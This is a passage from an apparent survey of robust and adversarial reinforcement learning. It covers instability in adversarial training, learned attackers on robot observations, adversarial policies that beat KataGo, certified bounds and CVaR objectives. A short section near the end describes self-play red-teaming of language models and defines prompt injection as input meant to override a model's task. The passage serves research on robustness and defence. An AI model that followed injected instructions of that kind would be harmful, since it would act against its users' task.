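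Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found a more serious problem in linear quadratic systems, where the alternating updates can make a stable system unstable even with exact gradients. One of their examples has a single state variable x, a control u and a disturbance w:

next x = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w

The agent minimises the total of x² + u² − 2.0736w² over all steps, and the opponent maximises it. The last term penalises the opponent for larger disturbances w. If the agent uses u = kx and the opponent uses w = −ℓx, each step multiplies x by 2.7 − 0.45k + 0.15ℓ. The system is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. At the equilibrium, k is about 5.50, ℓ is about 0.88 and the factor is about 0.36.

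Suppose training starts at k = 4.6 with no disturbance. The factor is 0.63, so the system is stable. The opponent then improves its policy by increasing ℓ, and the factor reaches 1 when ℓ is about 2.47. The cost per step is still about 9.5x² there, so the total cost grows without limit as ℓ approaches 2.47. The opponent therefore follows its gradient to that value, and the system becomes unstable before the agent has a turn to update.

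Starting at k = 6.6 avoids this, because the opponent has a best response, ℓ = −2.56, that leaves the system stable. The problem arises instead in the agent's turn. With ℓ fixed, the cost per step is about (k² − 12.6)x², which is negative once k falls below 3.55. Below that value, the agent benefits from a larger x because it increases the penalty on the opponent's disturbance. The agent's gradient therefore drives k down towards 2.92, where the factor reaches 1.

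In Zhang and colleagues' remedy, the agent must start with a controller that is already stable against its worst opponent. It then takes one small step at a time, and the opponent finds its full best response after each step. They prove that every later controller is then also stable against its worst opponent and that the agent's policy converges to the equilibrium. In their simulations, alternating single updates between the agent and the opponent also worked from such a start.

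The proof covers only linear systems, and the designer needs a robust controller before adversarial training starts. Zhang and colleagues suggest finding one by adjusting an ordinary stable controller until its H∞ norm, a measure of how strongly the system amplifies disturbances, falls below 1. They give no comparable proof for neural-network policies on nonlinear robots.

### Opponents that are too strong

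If the adversary can apply no force, the method of Pinto and colleagues is ordinary training. They note that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from completing its task. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, observe that when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. Such an adversary can even make the final policy less robust. Tessler and colleagues suggest that their method may have failed on InvertedPendulum because the adversary was too strong or because they had tuned the settings on Hopper.

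*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from simulated driving. The agent has to merge onto a highway before its ramp ends, while the opponent controls how aggressively another car accelerates. After about 20 training iterations, a zero-sum opponent had learned to block the lane before the agent could enter it, and the agent's return fell to the lowest possible value and stayed there.

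An agent can't learn when its opponent can hold every policy to the same return. Better optimisation wouldn't help, since every policy is then part of an equilibrium and has the same guaranteed minimum return. The designer has to limit the opponent's powers or change its objective. If the limit is too strict, though, the guarantee covers only mild disturbances.

### Training against several opponents

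Training against a population of opponents can stop the cycling. In the three-state example, suppose the agent faces one opponent for each model and maximises the lower of its two returns. Always using the same action fails against one of the opponents, so the best stationary policy is to choose at random.

A population of opponents is also less likely to miss the worst case. If each of five opponents in the startup problem independently had an even chance of finding p = 0.3, all five would miss it about 3% of the time. But opponents with the same design and training may all miss the same cases, and the lowest return against any of them is still only an upper bound on the floor.

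The related method in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) adds random noise to the gradient updates so that the players' parameters move through a range of policies instead of settling on one. It aims for a mixed equilibrium, in which each player draws its policy from a distribution. In simple two-dimensional problems, this kind of sampling tracked equilibria better than ordinary optimisation.

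A mixed equilibrium guarantees a minimum return on average over the agent's random draws. In the three-state example, an agent could pick one of the two actions by a coin toss and keep it for the whole run. Its average return is 2.37 under either model, but each run returns either 4.74 or 0.

### Leader–follower training

A policy is normally fixed before deployment, whatever the environment then does. Huang and colleagues therefore treat training as a Stackelberg game, in which the agent moves first as leader and the opponent responds as follower. The order matters if the agent's best policy depends on the opponent. With deterministic stationary policies in the three-state example, an agent that moves first can guarantee 0, while one that moves second can earn 4.74.

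In ordinary alternating training, each of the agent's updates treats the opponent as fixed. The leader's update also includes the opponent's expected reaction:

change in return = direct effect of the agent's change + effect of the opponent's response to it

This addresses the instability of alternating updates. The second term is zero if the game is zero-sum and the opponent is already playing its best response, because small changes in the opponent's policy then have no first-order effect on the return. The term matters when the opponent has not finished learning or has a different objective.

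Calculating the opponent's response requires second derivatives. The full matrix of these has about 33 million entries for a network with about 5,700 parameters, the size Pinto and colleagues used on Walker2d. Training also converges only to a local equilibrium, and only under certain regularity conditions, so a very different opponent could still push the return below the apparent lower bound.

### Opponents of limited rationality

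Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, start with an opponent that acts at random and gradually make it more effective. In each state, the opponent chooses action b with a probability proportional to

e^(−J(s, b)/τ)

where J(s, b) is the agent's return after b and τ is a temperature. A very high temperature makes all actions equally likely. As τ approaches zero, the opponent always chooses the most harmful one.

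If the agent takes the middle action in the startup problem, its returns at the three values of p are 0.4, 2.8 and 5.2. At τ = 24, the opponent chooses p = 0.3, the worst case for the agent, about 37% of the time, barely more than the 33% of a random choice. This rises to 67% at τ = 2.4 and almost 100% at τ = 0.24. So the agent faces something close to an average over models at the start and the worst case at the end.

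The method adjusts the temperature to the agent's progress, which addresses the difficulty of the optimisation and prevents a strong opponent from overwhelming an agent that has barely started to learn. Reddi and colleagues report better performance and robustness than the 2017 method on several MuJoCo movement and navigation tasks. The final opponent is meant to be fully rational, so it can still make the task impossible if its powers are too great. It can also miss the worst case if its estimates of J are wrong.

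### Partly cooperative opponents

Huang and colleagues also change what the opponent wants. They train a third agent, the oracle, to do as well as possible in whatever environment the opponent creates. The opponent then maximises

c × (−agent's return) + (1 − c) × oracle's return

With c = 1 the opponent is fully adversarial, and with c = 0.5 it maximises half the agent's regret. In the merging task, an opponent with c = 0.5 gains less from blocking the highway lane because the oracle can't merge either. Agents trained with c = 0.5 learned to enter the lane and move straight on to the next one. They received much higher rewards than agents trained against a zero-sum opponent across a range of aggressiveness levels.

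A second test used LunarLander, a simulated landing task, with delays between the agent's commands and their execution. The policies were robust when c was 0.4 or 0.5, too conservative at 0.6 and 1, and not robust at 0.

This change removes the equilibrium floor. Suppose the opponent in the startup problem uses c = 0.5. It responds to the middle action with p = 0.9, where the agent earns 5.2 and has a regret of 2.8. The risky action would earn −4 and the cautious one 1.8 against the opponent's responses to them, so the agent chooses the middle action. It earns 5.2 in training, but it could earn as little as 0.4, at p = 0.3. The opponent would switch to p = 0.3 only if c were above about 0.61.

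Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, discourage attacks on a robot that is already in a high-risk state, for instance when its torso is too low, by adding a penalty to the opponent's reward in such states. This is meant to avoid long stretches of training in which the robot has fallen over and learns little. In a simulated walking task, weaker attacks in risky states gave higher and more consistent returns than stronger attacks there or attacks that ignored risk.

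Wu and colleagues also address errors in the estimated returns. Their algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating returns. Under attack, the two estimates can differ so much that the lower one is far too low, so the method penalises large differences. Neither change guarantees a minimum return at deployment, where a gust can hit a robot that is already stumbling, a situation this opponent has an incentive to avoid.

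### Replacing the opponent's search with a formula

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, address blind spots and unstable training. They argue that an opponent choosing among sampled models can miss a worst case that lies between them. Their method uses the KL ball and dual formula from the previous section. It replaces the opponent that learns disturbances with a neural network that estimates λ, the formula's one free number, for each state and action.

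An error in λ is safer than a missed worst case. The worst value in the ball is the maximum of the formula over λ, so a poor choice of λ gives a value that is too low. In the two-state example from that section, the correct value is 8, while λ = 5 gives 7.3 and λ = 30 gives 7.5. This assumes that the averages in the formula are exact, but the algorithm estimates them from a limited number of next states and a learned critic, so its values can still be too high.

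A deterministic simulator has only one next state for each state and action, so a KL ball around it contains no alternatives. Kim and Sreenath therefore draw next states from several simulators with different physical parameters. They give more weight to simulators that lead to low-value states, but limit how far the weights can move from their starting point.

With equal starting weights and a KL limit of 0.27, applying this rule to the middle action's payoffs in the startup problem gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to p = 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, respectively. The weighted return is 1.42, which is more cautious than the plain average of 2.8 but still above the true floor of 0.4. The calculation also leaves out outcomes that none of the simulators can produce.

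On Walker2d, Kim and Sreenath varied mass, inertia, friction and motor torque from 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal values. Their policies lost a modest amount of return at the extremes, while the 2017 method gave unstable results.

They also simulated a quadrotor carrying a load on a cable. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m. The test used 0.5 kg and 1 m, with random forces up to twice as strong as in training. In flights that didn't crash, the load was typically 9.4 cm from its planned path with the new method and 15.2 cm with the 2017 method. The 2017 method crashed in 25% of flights. The new one crashed in none of its 20 flights, but that is too few to rule out a true crash rate as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

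## Does adversarial training hold against attackers it has not met?

A policy's return against its training opponent is only an upper bound on its worst-case return, so researchers also freeze the policy and train new attackers against it. A lower return against a new attacker lowers the upper bound. If the return doesn't drop, either the policy is robust or the new attacker has failed to learn.

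### Falsified observations

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020; not the Zhang, Hu and Başar of the previous section) studies attackers that falsify the policy's observations. It defines a state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which the attacker replaces the true state s with a report ŝ from a permitted set B(s), usually states close to s. As with the faulty sensors in the first section, the policy acts on ŝ, but the environment works as it did in training.

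When only the dynamics change, the policy still sees the true state and can prepare for the worst case in each state separately. When its readings are false, it may be unable to tell several states apart and so has to make the same choice in all of them.

In the startup problem, suppose p is 0.9 or 0.3 with equal odds and the agent reads a market report that states p. If the reports are accurate, the best policy takes the risky action after a report of 0.9 and the cautious action after a report of 0.3, which earns (8 + 0.6)/2 = 4.3 on average. If an attacker swaps the reports, the same policy averages (1.8 − 4)/2 = −1.1. Always taking the middle action averages 2.8 regardless of the reports, and no policy guarantees a higher average.

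However, the middle action gives a weaker guarantee than always taking the risky action at p = 0.9, which guarantees 8, or always taking the cautious action at p = 0.3, which guarantees 0.6. No policy can achieve both guarantees. Zhang and colleagues prove that such conflicts can leave these problems without a stationary policy that is best in every state. Some randomised policies also do better than any deterministic one.

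### Smoothness penalties

A policy that reacts little to small changes in its readings gives the attacker little to work with. Zhang and colleagues prove that the most an attacker can take from the return is

2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) × (largest reward) × (largest change in the action distribution)

where the last factor is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at s and at any permitted ŝ. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the first two factors come to about 19,800. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can cost more than 200. The bound improves on that only if the action probabilities change by less than about 1%.

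The bound is therefore more useful as a reason for a training method than as a guarantee. The method penalises differences between the action distributions at s and at nearby states. Zhang and colleagues combined it with several algorithms, including Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common successor to TRPO. The penalty can lower the return when the readings are honest. In the example with market reports, a policy that ignores the reports completely earns 2.8, 1.5 less than the best policy earns with honest reports.

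### A learned attacker against smooth policies

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested these policies with a stronger attacker. Like the opponents in the previous section, this attacker learns by standard reinforcement learning against a frozen policy, but it acts by feeding the policy false readings. It needs no access to the policy's parameters.

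The tests used four MuJoCo tasks. The attacker could change each number in the observation by at most 0.05 to 0.15, depending on the task. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes, and "earlier attacks" means the lowest return under five older attack methods.

| Task | Ordinary PPO, no attack | Ordinary PPO, learned attacker | Smooth policy, no attack | Smooth policy, earlier attacks | Smooth policy, learned attacker |
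|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 | 636 | 3705 | 1130 | 1076 |
| Walker2d | 4472 | 1086 | 4487 | 3668 | 2908 |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 | −660 | 3632 | 3283 | 3028 |
| Ant | 5687 | −872 | 4292 | 3412 | 2511 |

The penalty helped on every task, but the learned attacker did more damage than any earlier attack. On HalfCheetah, the smooth policy lost only 17% of its return under attack, but its return without an attack was about half that of ordinary PPO.

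Zhang and colleagues argue that smoothness addresses the way a neural network can overreact to small changes in its input, but that a policy can be fragile even without a network. They show this with an agent that stores its policy in a table and walks across a grid with traps. An attacker that shifts the reported position by one square can repeatedly lead the agent into a trap. A policy with memory almost removes the effect of this attacker, because past readings and actions help reveal the true position.

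Their own defence therefore alternates between training an LSTM policy, which has memory, and training an attacker against it. The most robust version also keeps a smoothness penalty. On Ant, it scored 5359 without an attack and averaged at least 3765 under every attack they tried, compared with 2511 for a policy trained with the smoothness penalty alone.

### A newer attacker against the new defence

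Later in 2021, *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* introduced an attacker that is more efficient when observations contain many numbers. One part of the attacker learns which change in the agent's behaviour would do the most harm, and the other, which needs access to the policy's network, computes a false observation to cause that change. The permitted changes to the observations were the same as before.

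| Task | Smooth policy, newer attacker | Alternating training, earlier attacks | Alternating training, newer attacker | Retrained with newer attacker, newer attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 856 | 1772 | 1232 | 2521 |
| Walker2d | 1042 | 3239 | 1224 | 2248 |
| HalfCheetah | 2512 | 4806 | 2576 | 3840 |
| Ant | −1296 | 3765 | 220 | 2986 |

On Ant, the policy's lowest measured score under attack fell from 3765 to 220, although the policy and the permitted size of the changes stayed the same. The earlier score was higher because the earlier attackers were weaker.

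The last column gives the results of alternating training with the newer attacker. Policies trained this way did much better against that attacker and had the highest average return over the five attacks in the comparison on all four tasks. But training with a stronger attacker didn't give better protection against every weaker one. On Hopper, the policy trained with the newer attacker earned 2521 against that attacker but only 1529 against the learned attacker from the earlier paper, while the policy trained with the older attacker earned 1772 against the older attacker.

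### Opponents that share the environment

Most attackers can't edit a robot's sensor readings, but they may be able to act where the robot can see them. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied this case in games between two simulated robots. The policies under attack had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps through self-play, in which agents play against copies or earlier versions of each other. Each attacker trained against one frozen policy for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the policy it attacked.

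In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker won 47% of games, while the attacker won 86% without standing up. The attacker's body position led the runner's network to choose bad actions, and the runner often fell without any contact.

Gleave and colleagues checked this explanation by hiding the opponent's position from the runner. The "blind" runner won 99% of games against the attacker but did worse than before against the normal blocker. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner. However, attackers won less often than normal opponents against two of the three policies in a sumo game between humanoids, where falling means losing.

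The defence was to continue training the runner against the attacker. This cut the attacker's win rate to about 10%, but the runner could no longer play well against the normal blocker. A second version, trained against a random mixture of the two opponents, resisted the attacker about as well, but the normal blocker now won 57% of games.

Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against both defended runners. The new attackers won at least as often as the first attacker had against the original runner, but they used a different method, lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging, because the defence seems to have blocked attacks that work purely by confusing the runner. They suggest training against a growing and more varied pool of opponents.

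### Attacks on Go programs

Simulated humanoids are not especially good at their games, but highly skilled agents can also have weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. The Go program KataGo plays far better than any human, yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that won 973 of 1,000 games against it. The attacker loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by steering it into positions with a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo misjudges.

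KataGo's developer added such positions to its training. The original attacker then won none of 400 games against a version that searched ahead before each move, but it succeeded again after further training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then systematically tested three defences.

Go should be a favourable case for robustness. Each player has a limited set of legal moves, so an attacker has few ways to interfere. The game is also zero-sum, so defending against attackers need not conflict with playing well. Human players can easily learn to avoid the ring-shaped trap.

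The first defence, used by KataGo's developer, was to start some self-play games from hand-written positions of the dangerous type. These made up 0.08% of games at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The third defence tested whether the weakness came from the type of network. It replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

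In the table, "visits" measures how far the defended program searches before each move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level with 64 visits.

| Defence | New attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | new type of attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 version | ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
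| Nine rounds of alternating training | final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2024 version had trained on positions from both attacks that beat the December version, but it still lost more than half its games to another variant of the ring attack. All the attackers in the nine-round series also used variants of this attack. Tseng and colleagues note that the differences between variants are subtle to a human, but that the program's defence against one didn't reliably work against the next.

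Alternating training made attacks harder, and the final defender beat all eight earlier attackers in the series. The separately trained attacker won most games at 512 visits after using less than 5% of the defender's training compute, but it rarely won at 4,096, even with further training. The final attacker in the series used 26% of the defender's compute and still won 42% of games at the highest search level. Testing only the separate attacker at high search would have made this defence look almost complete.

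A defender may also look robust in training because its attacker has stopped improving. Three of the nine attackers did relatively badly against their own defenders, but the ninth attacker beat those defenders too, which suggests that the three had stopped improving. *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoid robots, raises the same concern that the policy can overfit to a weak attacker in zero-sum training. Its method therefore rewards the attacker for causing safety failures as well as for lowering the policy's return.

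Tseng and colleagues found that defending a Go program against any one fixed attack takes little compute. In the alternating training, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, but that researchers would first need ways to find varied attacks with less compute.

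### Certified bounds

A certificate replaces the search for attackers with a proof that covers all of them up to a stated size. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a bound for false observations. Before each decision, the agent adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in its observation. The attacker may also change the observations, using everything it has seen so far, but has a total budget B for the whole episode:

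√(sum of the squares of all changes) ≤ B

Suppose the noisy policy reaches a goal, such as a total reward above some level, with probability p when there is no attack. Under any attack within the budget, it reaches the goal with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The idea behind the proof is that the observations are already noisy, so a small shift looks much like ordinary noise and can change the odds of any outcome only slightly.

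| Success without attack | Guarantee at B = σ/2 | at B = σ | at B = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 63% |
| 95% | 87% | 74% | 36% |
| 80% | 63% | 44% | 12% |

The guarantee requires the agent to act on noisy observations, which lowers its return. Suppose the attack budget is 2 and the agent succeeds 99% of the time without attack under noise with σ = 1. Its success rate under attack is then guaranteed to be at least 63%. Doubling the noise raises this guarantee to 74% if success without attack falls only to 95%, but lowers it to 44% if success without attack falls to 80%.

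To estimate p, Kumar and colleagues ran the noisy policy for 10,000 episodes and used a 95% confidence bound. For tasks with many possible scores, they applied the formula to each score level and combined the results into a bound on the average return. Earlier certificates checked that the agent's action stayed the same at each step, and failed if a single action could change. The new bound allows harmless changes, such as a different move in Pong while the ball is far away.

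On cart-pole and a one-point version of Pong, the guaranteed average return was higher than the return of an undefended agent under an actual attack. But the certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong. The budget covers the whole episode, so a longer episode leaves less of it for each step.

The perturbations in the MuJoCo tests were far larger by this measure. On Walker2d, the attacker could change each of 17 numbers by up to 0.05 at every step, for a total of up to 0.05 × √17,000, or about 6.5, over 1,000 steps. Covering that total with B = σ would require noise with a standard deviation of about 6.5 in each number, 130 times the largest change the attacker could make to it. Such noise would probably hide most of the useful information.

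Kumar and colleagues show that no better bound is possible without further assumptions about the task or the policy. In their experiments, the noisy agents resisted actual attacks much better than the certificate guaranteed. They note that either the bound may be loose for these tasks or the attacks may have been weak.

*CROP* (2021) gives lower bounds on the average return and on a chosen percentile of returns, while *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses optimisation to search directly for the lower bound on the average. All these certificates cover only false observations. Kumar and colleagues measure p by running episodes in a particular environment, so their figure no longer applies if a heavier load or a slippery floor changes p at deployment.

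### Language models

Developers have also begun to train language models against learned attackers. The attacker writes text intended to make the language model, the defender, misbehave, and both models improve by reinforcement learning.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a single model alternates between attacker and defender. In one experiment with 1,000 different starting prompts, its attacks were more varied than those of a model trained only as an attacker, which came to rely on a few themes whatever the prompt. Variety matters because the Go defences failed against variants missing from their training. Even so, one model wrote all the self-play attacks, so they may all miss the same weaknesses.

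*GPT-Red* (2026) trains one attacker with a set of different defender models. The attacker finds a strategy that works, the defenders learn to resist it, and the attacker moves on to another. This resembles the alternating rounds in Go, where each defender also learned to beat the previous attacker.

The experiments in *GPT-Red* test the attacker, not the defender, against unfamiliar opponents. An attacker that trained alone did better against the defender it had trained with and worse against defenders it had not met. *GPT-Red* also compares models trained against different attackers by their average robustness to direct prompt injection, in which the input contains instructions meant to override the model's task. This comparison can show which attacker produces the better defender on average, but a rare attack that nearly always succeeds would hardly affect the average.

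Attack success rates during self-play measure only how defenders perform against the attacker they are training with, not how they would perform against a different one. We can't infer that from the variety of attacks in the 2025 experiment either. To test it, researchers would freeze the defender, train a new attacker from a different starting model with enough compute to keep improving, and report its success rate separately for each type of attack. Human testers could add attacks that a learned attacker is unlikely to find.

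## Are these different problems or one problem with different settings?

For a single decision, the objectives in the previous sections all fit one formula:

max over π of min over μ in M of E[J_p(π)], p drawn from μ

Here the ambiguity set M is a set of probability distributions over the models in P. This formula is the distributionally robust objective from the first section, and the other objectives follow from particular choices of M.

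If M contains only the distribution ω, the adversary has no choice, and the formula gives the average return under ω, which is the soft-robust objective. If M contains every distribution on P, the formula gives the worst-case objective, because an average can't be lower than the smallest return in it, and a distribution that puts all its weight on the worst model reaches that return. Minimax regret also fits if the designer first subtracts from J_p(π) the best return any policy can earn under p.

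Adversarial training fits when the opponent affects the agent only through the next state, for example by pushing it. If the opponent in state s takes action b with probability ν(b | s), the agent faces an ordinary MDP with transition probabilities

p_ν(s, a, s′) = Σ ν(b | s) p(s, a, b, s′)

where the sum runs over the opponent's actions. Each opponent policy therefore corresponds to one model, and together these models form the uncertainty set. The set is s-rectangular because the opponent chooses separately in each state without seeing the agent's action, and it is convex because the opponent can randomise. In the startup problem, an opponent that randomises between p = 0.3 and p = 0.9 can produce any success probability in between.

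### Between the average and the worst case

One way to choose a set between these extremes is to start from reference weights and cap the weight the adversary can give any one model. Suppose the three startup models have equal reference weights and the cap is c. All three actions earn least at p = 0.3, so the adversary gives that model as much weight as the cap allows, then does the same for p = 0.6 and gives the rest to p = 0.9.

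| Cap c | Weights on p = 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | Share of models averaged | Risky | Middle | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | all | 2 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | worst 66.7% | −1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 8/9 | 8/9, 1/9, 0 | worst 37.5% | −3.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | worst 33.3% | −4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

For a cap c between 1/2 and 1, the middle action is worth 2.8 − 2.4c and the cautious action is worth 1.2 − 0.6c. The cautious action is therefore better only when c is above 8/9, close to the cap of 1 that allows the full worst case.

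The third column follows from the cap. A cap of c lets the adversary multiply each reference weight of 1/3 by up to 3c. It applies this multiplier to the worst models until the weights add up to 1, which covers a fraction 1/(3c) of the reference distribution. The result is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction ε of models:

CVaR = min over μ ≤ ω/ε of E[J_p(π)] = max over b of { b − E[max(b − J_p(π), 0)]/ε }

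The expression on the right replaces the search over distributions with a search over one number, b, as the dual formulas for divergence balls do. For the middle action with ε = 2/3, the best b is 2.8. The shortfalls below b under the three models are 2.4, 0 and 0, which average 0.8. Dividing by 2/3 gives 1.2, and 2.8 − 1.2 = 1.6, as in the table.

The percentile criterion, which maximises the return achieved with a chosen probability, doesn't fit the common formula. Under that formula, a mixture of two policies never scores lower than the worse of the two, but under the percentile criterion it can. Suppose policy A returns 0, 10 and 10 under three equally likely models, and policy B returns 10, 0 and 10. Each achieves 10 with a probability of at least 60%, so both score 10 at that threshold. Choosing between them by a coin toss gives average returns of 5, 5 and 10, which lowers the score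 to 5. Lobo and colleagues also object that the percentile criterion ignores how bad the returns below the percentile are, whereas CVaR includes them.

### Combining the mean with the tail

Their own objective, also called soft-robust, is a weighted sum of the average return and CVaR:

(1 − λ) × average return + λ × CVaR

With λ = 0 this is the average return, and with λ = 1 it is CVaR. Lobo and colleagues prove that it equals the lowest average return over all distributions μ that satisfy

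(1 − λ)ω ≤ μ ≤ (1 − λ + λ/ε)ω

The lower limit comes from the average-return term, which always uses the reference weights. The upper limit adds the most weight the CVaR term can put on one model.

In the startup problem with λ = 1/2 and ε = 1/3, each model's weight must lie between 1/6 and 2/3. The adversary puts 2/3 on the worst model and 1/6 on each of the others, so the middle action is worth 1.6. This equals half its average of 2.8 plus half its worst value of 0.4. The CVaR objective with a cap of 1/2 also gives 1.6, but it puts no weight on p = 0.9. A policy that did better only at p = 0.9 would therefore score higher under the combined objective but not under that CVaR objective.

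Lobo and colleagues also prove that, if the prior is right, the policy's true return is on average at least as high as the value of this objective.

Finding the best policy is NP-hard, so the problem is approximated in two steps. The first step replaces the average return under each distribution μ with the return of the average model under μ. The second lets the adversary choose a different μ in every state, which makes the uncertainty set rectangular, so the robust Bellman equation applies. The second step can only lower the value, but the first can raise or lower it, as the two-state process in the soft-robust section showed. The computed value is therefore not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the original objective.

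The error from the first step is at most

γ/(1 − γ) × (largest reward) × (largest difference in state visits between two models)

where visits count for less the later they occur. At γ = 0.9 with rewards between −1 and 1, the first factor is 9. The difference in visits can be as large as 18, since all the models share the same distribution over starting states. Returns lie between −10 and 10, so the error can't exceed 20 in any case. The bound improves on this limit only if the visits differ by less than about 2.2, which is about 12% of the maximum difference.

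### Training on the worst runs

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, apply CVaR to neural-network policies for simulated robots. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. It draws 240 models from a reference distribution over physical parameters such as mass and friction.
2. It runs the current policy once in each model.
3. It keeps the runs whose returns are in the lowest fraction ε. With ε = 0.1, that is 24 runs.
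4. It uses only those runs to update the policy with TRPO.

Setting ε = 1 keeps every run, which is ordinary domain randomization. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that starting with a small ε made learning unstable because the policy also needs good runs to learn from, so they began with ε = 1 and lowered it later. They call the method a form of adversarial training, although it has no learned opponent. It could equally be called distributionally robust training with a cap on each run's weight.

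The table gives returns over a grid of physical parameters for several settings of ε.

| Training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1710 | 352 | 414 |
| ε = 1 | 3224 | 1198 | 1354 |
| ε = 0.2 | 3097 | 1527 | 1833 |
| ε = 0.1 | 3063 | 1618 | 2848 |
| ε = 0.05 | 2889 | 1662 | 2633 |

Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 reduced the mean return by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. Lowering it again to 0.05 reduced the mean by another 6% and also reduced the 10th percentile, while the 5th hardly changed. This may be because each update then used only 12 runs.

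The algorithm is more cautious than its stated objective when outcomes are very random. The objective averages over the models with the lowest expected returns, but the algorithm keeps the runs with the lowest actual returns, which can result from bad luck as well as a bad model. In the startup problem with equal weights, 40% of ventures fail. If ε is 40% or less, all the runs kept for the middle action are failures that return −2, so the cautious action, which returns 0 on failure, does better. Judged by actual returns, the cautious action beats the middle one whenever ε is below 60%, compared with 37.5% under the stated objective.

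The result also depends on the reference distribution, which Rajeswaran and colleagues update by Bayes' rule with data from the target system. In one test, the target's mass and friction were far from the likely values in the initial distribution, but five runs on the target were enough to find a policy that hopped forward without falling.

### Risk measures

CVaR is a coherent risk measure, one that scores an uncertain return by its lowest average over some set of distributions. According to Lobo and colleagues, Xu and Mannor proved that optimising any coherent risk measure is equivalent to solving a robust MDP, provided that no run visits a state twice.

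Some other risk-sensitive objectives correspond to a penalty on the adversary instead of a fixed set. For a return Z with distribution p,

−τ log E[e^(−Z/τ)] = min over q of { average of Z under q + τ × KL distance of q from p }

The left side is a standard way to penalise variable returns. It is also the first term of the KL dual formula in the section on distributional robustness, with τ in place of λ.

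In a problem with several stages, a designer can apply a risk measure once to the total return or separately at each stage. *Mathematical Foundations of Distributionally Robust Multistage Optimization* (2021) rewrites a risk-averse multistage problem as a game against an opponent who chooses a distribution at every stage. Applying the measure at each stage can be much more pessimistic than applying it to the total. Suppose two fair coin tosses each pay 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the risk measure is the average of the worst half of outcomes. The result is 0.5 if the measure is applied to the total, but 0 if it is applied to each toss and the results are added.

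### Regularisation as robustness

Many reinforcement learning algorithms add a regulariser, a term in the objective that favours some policies over others whatever they earn. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, show that regularised MDPs are robust MDPs with uncertain rewards. For example, suppose the reward of each action in a state may be wrong, and the square root of the sum of the squared errors is at most k. The worst average reward in that state is then

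Σ π(a)r(a) − k√(Σ π(a)²)

The second term, the regulariser, is largest when the policy always takes the same action, because the adversary can then use its whole budget on that action. In the startup problem with p known to be 0.6 and k = 2, always taking the middle action guarantees 0.8, while taking it 60% of the time and the risky action 40% of the time guarantees 1.04.

Planning for these reward errors can take no more time than ordinary regularised planning. Li and Shapiro (2023) reach a similar result in *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* by treating the problem as a game. They show that a problem with uncertain costs reduces to an ordinary MDP whose costs depend on the policy.

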